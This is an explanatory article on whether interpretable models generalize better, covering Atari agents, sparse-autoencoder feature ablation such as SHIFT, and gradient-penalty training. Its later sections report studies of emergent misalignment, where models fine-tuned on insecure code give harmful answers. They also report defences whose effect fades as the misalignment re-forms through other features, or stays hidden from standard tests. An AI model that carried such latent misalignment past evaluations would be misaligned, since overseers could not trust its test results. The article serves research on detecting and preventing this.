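An agent that fails in a harder game may simply lack the skill. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore tested agents mostly on easier versions of games they had already learned. The researchers stopped all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, and removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo.

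About 130 people also tried 15 of the altered games, each person playing one. Their scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one and fell clearly in another, a version of Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. People always played the altered version last, so practice could explain some of the improvement, whereas the agents did no further learning.

Every type of agent tested did worse overall on the altered games. The readable agents with decision trees had the smallest relative loss, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. All the object-based agents coped well with colour changes, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. In this comparison, the readable agents' advantage was clearest where the change affected something their inputs left out.

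An agent that loses a smaller share of its performance can still have a lower score. IMPALA, an image-based agent, lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15 games, but on average it still played the altered games better than human experts play the originals. A user might prefer IMPALA for its scores or the tree for its predictable behaviour.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a set of Atari games from scratch and tested image-based agents on altered versions of 15 of them. The agents again lost performance under most changes, including simplifications, and the same shortcut appeared in Kangaroo. The researchers warn that some alterations change the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score isn't always a failure to generalize.

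### Positions relative to the player

The trees also had calculated distances to work with, and these might explain some of their robustness. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of input in agents that are not readable. They gave the same networks either each object's position on the screen or its position relative to a chosen object, usually the player:

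relative position = object's position − player's position.

If the player is at (40, 80) and a ball is at (60, 75), the ball's position relative to the player is (20, −5). Moving the whole scene ten pixels to the right changes both screen positions but not the relative position. The agent therefore receives the same input and doesn't have to relearn its response for every part of the screen.

These are the losses in performance when the researchers shifted the whole picture, and when they used altered games like those above:

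| Network | Input | Loss, shifted picture | Loss, altered games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | screen positions | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer | relative positions | 1% | 4% |
| Simple network | screen positions | 44% | 62% |
| Simple network | relative positions | 5% | 7% |
| Image network | pixels | 88% | 7% |

Only the coordinates changed within each pair, so they account for the difference. Switching to relative positions made both networks far more robust without making either readable. But the image network lost only 7% on the altered games, so on that test relative positions mostly removed a weakness that screen positions had introduced. Image-based agents did much worse in the study with human players, which shows how much these results depend on the choice of games and measure.

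People still have to choose the reference object. In a simple game of tag, an agent made 22.4 catches per episode when trained with positions relative to itself, 1.8 with screen positions, and 0.7 with positions relative to an irrelevant moving object.

Relative positions alone wouldn't prevent the Pong shortcut either, because the readable agent learned to use the opponent's height relative to the agent's own paddle.

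### Do varied levels make agents readable?

Agents that generalize well might be easier to interpret even if interpretability doesn't cause generalization. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that varied training produces both. According to their diversity hypothesis, interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. An agent can memorize a few levels, but when trained on thousands it has to learn to recognize walls, enemies and other objects that people also recognize.

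They tested this by training image networks on between 100 and 100,000 CoinRun levels, two for each number of levels. In a middle layer of each network, they identified eight features, each a combination of neurons that tended to respond together. Two researchers, who were not told how many levels each network had trained on, then judged whether each feature consistently detected the same kind of object and whether its effect on the predicted reward made sense.

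These are averages over the two networks and, for the features, the two judges:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed over 99% of their training levels. The ones trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level took, and their features often responded to irrelevant background objects.

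The overall trend is strong, but between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the networks got better at new levels while their features became no more interpretable. The judgements were also subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess the number of training levels from how smoothly the predicted reward changed, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and direct follow-up tests are hard to find.

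The interpretable features affected the agent's behavior. When the researchers edited a network trained on many levels so that it ignored its buzzsaw feature, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised that share to 32.2%, so the network must also have detected them in a way the researchers had not found.

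If the hypothesis is right, a link between readable features and good generalization doesn't mean that forcing a network to be readable will help it generalize. The new levels in this experiment came from the same generator as the training levels, so the test was in distribution. Langosco and colleagues' agents also trained on varied levels and could handle new layouts, but they learned the wrong goal because the coin's position never varied. An agent can therefore have a clear, accurate feature for coins and still run past them.

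The Pong agent is a rough test of the opposite question, whether readability affects generalization. Its features were readable from the start, but it learned to follow the opponent, which followed the ball in every training game. To compare the two remedies, researchers could train the same agent with the opponent standing still in a small share of games, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, and check whether it learns to follow the ball without anyone reading its tree.

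## Does the gain come from the constraint or from people acting on it?

Researchers fixed the readable Pong agent by reading its decision tree and removing a misleading input. Some training methods routinely make this kind of correction by having a person mark some of a model's features or inputs as irrelevant, so that the model must work without them. To measure what the person contributes, researchers can replace those judgements with random ones, or use the same information without reading the model.

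### Deleting features that look irrelevant

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a way to edit a trained classifier by hand. It was tested on a linear classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained on short professional biographies. All the professors in the training set were male and all the nurses were female, so a classifier could separate the two groups by profession or by gender. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

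They first trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the language model's internal activity x as a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error.

Each v is a fixed direction called a feature, each f measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Most of the f's are zero at any point in a text. Machine learning researchers rated the features most important to this task an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the most important neurons.

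Marks and colleagues then estimated how much each feature affected the classifier and found 67 that mattered. They read the text that activated each one most strongly and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. One of the 55 responded to female-related words in women's biographies, while the 12 they kept included a feature for nursing terms. They set the 55 features to zero and, in a second version, also retrained the linear layer on the original biographies.

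These are the results on the balanced test set, in percent. A perfect profession classifier would match gender 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed after reading them | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
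| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Bottleneck with 20 chosen keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT did as well on average as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors.

### Reading features or using labels

The two rows with gender labels show what the autoencoder adds when both methods have the same information. Removing features gave 88.5% accuracy and removing neurons gave 75.5%, so the features must have separated gender from profession more cleanly. That advantage would exist even if nobody could interpret the features. Interpreting them lets people choose which ones to remove without gender labels. Marks and colleagues tried to choose neurons this way too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

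They don't include a control that deletes 55 features at random. On average, it would delete about ten of the 12 features they judged relevant, so it would probably do badly.

The keyword bottleneck suggests that much of the gain doesn't require inspecting the model's features. A classifier received only each biography's similarity to 20 hand-picked words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure". This raised accuracy by 21 points, compared with 27 for SHIFT before retraining.

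Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT to compare autoencoders, using a language model instead of a person to judge the features. They also tried skipping the judge and removing the features that contributed most to a separate classifier trained to detect the spurious signal, and found this a good stand-in for the original method. Scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81, though that doesn't show they were equally high. Still, someone who already has gender labels may not need to read any features.

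Marks and colleagues also knew what to look for, because they had built the gender problem into the data. Using judges who didn't know about it would better test whether people can find an unexpected shortcut with SHIFT.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tests whether it matters which features are blocked in a model trained on clinical text. Blocking features related to artifacts in the records improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. This rules out the idea that blocking features helps no matter which ones are chosen. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, since mortality features presumably carry much of the useful signal. Blocking random features would be a more neutral control.

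An edit's effect can also depend on which autoencoder is used. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used different random seeds to train autoencoders on image models, then matched their features by direction. Removing a feature and removing its match had nearly the same effect on the image model's output for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting. Two people who remove what looks like the same feature may therefore change the model in different ways.

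### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier after training. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes unwanted directions while a model is still learning and leaves the training data unchanged. If v is an unwanted direction of length one, the method replaces the model's internal activity h with

h − (h·v)v.

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Later layers never receive the first component, so training can't reduce the loss by using it.

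One use of this kind of projection is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found the directions to project out by having a 14-billion-parameter model process identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recording how its internal activity differed. Projecting these directions out during fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Projecting out the same number of random directions had no effect, so the choice of directions mattered.

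But the projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. If a model learns nothing from the bad examples, it has nothing to generalize, so this isn't yet evidence that the projection can control how a model generalizes what it learns. All of the results come from a single model.

The timing of an intervention can matter as much as the choice of features. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studies a model that picked up an unwanted behaviour from examples framed as warnings. Setting four associated features to zero while the model generated text left the behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning with the identified features held at zero reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability.

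Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of a projection and largely preserved the narrow behaviour. For features that rise with misalignment, their penalty is

λ × max(0, activity now − activity before fine-tuning)².

If a feature rises from 2 to 5, the penalty is 9λ, but if it falls from 2 to 1, there is no penalty. For features that fall with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead. The penalty cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data. The models became only about 4% worse at the narrow task, which was to give bad advice or write vulnerable code, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

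Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the original model with a copy that had already become misaligned, looked for features that differed, and kept those that could both cause the misalignment in the original and reduce it in the copy. This selection relied on an example of the failure and didn't require anyone to interpret the features.

The same kind of information can instead be used to select training data. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares five defences, including steering the model with an "evil" direction. The best overall was mixing in ordinary examples, selected by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them. This method also requires a misaligned model, but it doesn't use features. Comparing it with BLOCK-EM on the same models would show what the features add.

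### Penalizing the wrong explanation

A heat map can't change a finished model, but it can if it becomes part of the training loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had people mark the irrelevant parts of each input. Their loss is

prediction error + λ × Σ (A × gradient)² + a small penalty on the weights,

where A is 1 for an input marked irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient measures how much the model's log probabilities change when that input changes slightly. Training therefore pushes the model to ignore the marked inputs.

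One experiment used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade corresponded to the digit in training but was random in the test. A standard network scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% when trained and tested on digits without squares. Penalizing the gradient on the squares raised the test score back to 96%.

The method also worked when nobody pointed out the squares. Ross and colleagues trained a network, marked the pixels it relied on most, and trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels. The second network also recovered the baseline accuracy. But repeating the process eventually led some networks back to the squares, so somebody still has to choose among the networks, as with Teney and colleagues' 32. A general penalty on gradients, which is like marking every pixel, uses even less information, and it made little or no difference in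 that earlier study.

The method does worse on real X-rays. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect enlarged hearts. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection of X-rays, and in the test 90% came from another. The researchers masked the edges of the images, where differences between the collections were visible. A standard network ranked a random sick patient above a random healthy one 70% of the time. With the penalty from Ross and colleagues, this fell to 57%. Scrambling the masked pixels during training gave 77%, although the results varied a lot between runs.

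In a second test, on pneumonia, experts had drawn boxes around the signs of disease. The standard network scored 20%, far below chance, because it relied on the angle of the X-ray. The most successful method scored 68%. It trained the network to have similar internal activity whether or not the area outside the boxes was scrambled. Yet its heat maps overlapped with the experts' boxes less than the standard network's did. Without the misleading correlation between angle and pneumonia, the same method lowered the score from 76% to 60%.

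These scores also benefited from knowledge of the shift, because Viviano and colleagues tuned every method on validation images with the reversed correlation. A hospital might not have such images.

### When random cues work just as well

The clearest random control comes from models that answer questions about images. In the VQA-CPv2 dataset, the usual answer to each type of question changes between training and test, so a model that ignores the image and guesses from the question does badly. Two methods, HINT and SCR, train a model to be more sensitive to image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated this with the wrong regions. These are the accuracies on shifted test data, in percent:

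| Regions the model learns to use | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed during training | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The model without either method scored 40.1%, so the methods added eight or nine points. That gain did not depend on where people had looked. Shrestha and colleagues got 48.9% without any regions, by adding a loss that pushed the scores for all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data.

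All of these methods reduced training accuracy, which fell from 84.0% to 73.9% for HINT with human cues. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the model rely less on which answers were common in training. This helps when different answers are common at test time but hurts otherwise. On a dataset without that shift, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

### A guide that no person made

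In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine an explanation penalty with adversarial training. The penalty pushes the model's heat map towards a guide, which by default is a greyscale copy of the photograph. They expect the copy to highlight the outlines of objects, but for a black dog on snow it would be brightest on the snow.

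They trained on one of four collections of photographs and tested on the other three. Over all 12 pairings, ordinary training averaged 61.5%, their method 65.9%, and a general, uninformed penalty on gradients 63.6%. The penalty therefore achieved nearly half of their method's gain over ordinary training.

They also varied the guide for models trained on one of the collections, Caltech101. These are averages over the other three:

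| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.9 |
| Greyscale guide with heavy noise | 38.4 |
| Greyscale guide | 41.3 |
| General gradient penalty, no guide | 43.0 |
| Greyscale guide, smoother heat maps | 45.1 |
| Guide labelled by people | 47.5 |

Human labels improved the greyscale guide's result by about six points, so accurate information helped here, unlike in the question-answering experiment. But the greyscale guide did worse than the penalty with no guide, and computing the heat maps differently added nearly four points without any new information.

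The method's largest gains were in accuracy under attack, and these came from adversarial training rather than the explanations. In tests on the same collections used for training, removing the explanation penalty raised average accuracy under attack from 62.8% to 64.0%.

### Who should get the credit?

One view is that the gain depends on both the constraint and the person acting on it, because people can only correct what they can understand. SHIFT supports this view, since the researchers could choose among 67 features because they could read them, but couldn't do so with neurons. Marks and colleagues also point out that examples that distinguish the two rules are sometimes unavailable, for instance when each class comes from a different source. Labels can't replace reading the features in such cases, because there are no suitable examples to label.

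The opposing view is that the gain comes from the person's information about the shift, which any model could use. Many features in the biography classifier detected gendered pronouns or names. Someone who knew this could delete those words from the biographies and train an ordinary classifier. Similarly, painting over the opponent's paddle could help an uninterpretable Pong agent. Deleting the words wouldn't remove subtler clues to gender, but it would be a good baseline for SHIFT.

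The second view seems to be the better-supported explanation of why the corrected models generalize. Gender labels worked as well on average as reading the features, and BLOCK-EM chose its features by comparing two models. Readability matters more for how people get the information. It can also make their effort more effective, because removing a feature affects every future input, while correcting concepts at test time helps with one image at a time.

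The time it takes to get the information therefore matters. Reading 67 features might take an afternoon, and in the same afternoon someone might be able to find and label a few hundred biographies of male nurses and female professors. An experiment that gave both approaches the same number of hours would show whether readability saves work.

### What can replace a blocked feature

Training can still reward a model for using the information that a blocked feature represented. If gender still predicts the label in training, a model that can no longer use pronouns may learn to use hobbies or the names of women's colleges instead. Those clues would be harder for a reader to recognize as signs of gender.

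This apparently didn't happen with SHIFT. Gender still predicted every training label during retraining, yet the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 54.0% to 52.0%. But Marks and colleagues retrained only the final linear layer, so the language model couldn't build new features.

BLOCK-EM changes the language model itself, and the misalignment returned after prolonged fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had started to produce it through other features or layers. They could partly restore the protection by modifying the method. Nadaf edited a model's weights to clear the unwanted directions, but the misaligned tendency remained, and about 97% of the activity that carried it had formed again inside those directions. Checking the same directions again would reveal the problem in Nadaf's model but could miss it in a model that uses new features.

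In the X-ray experiments, networks trained to ignore the area outside a mask still responded to that area in the test. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the networks learned patterns from inside the mask that also occur outside it. Masking an area may therefore not stop a network from learning a misleading pattern that also appears elsewhere in the image.

A failure can also become less visible without anyone blocking a feature. In *Conditional misalignment*, Tan and Evans (2026) studied three defences against emergent misalignment that change the training data or prompts. The defences reduced or eliminated misaligned answers on the usual test questions, but these answers returned when the questions resembled the training data. Models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings. Tests of feature blocking should include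 questions that resemble the training data, since a low rate of misaligned answers on the standard questions could hide the same failure.
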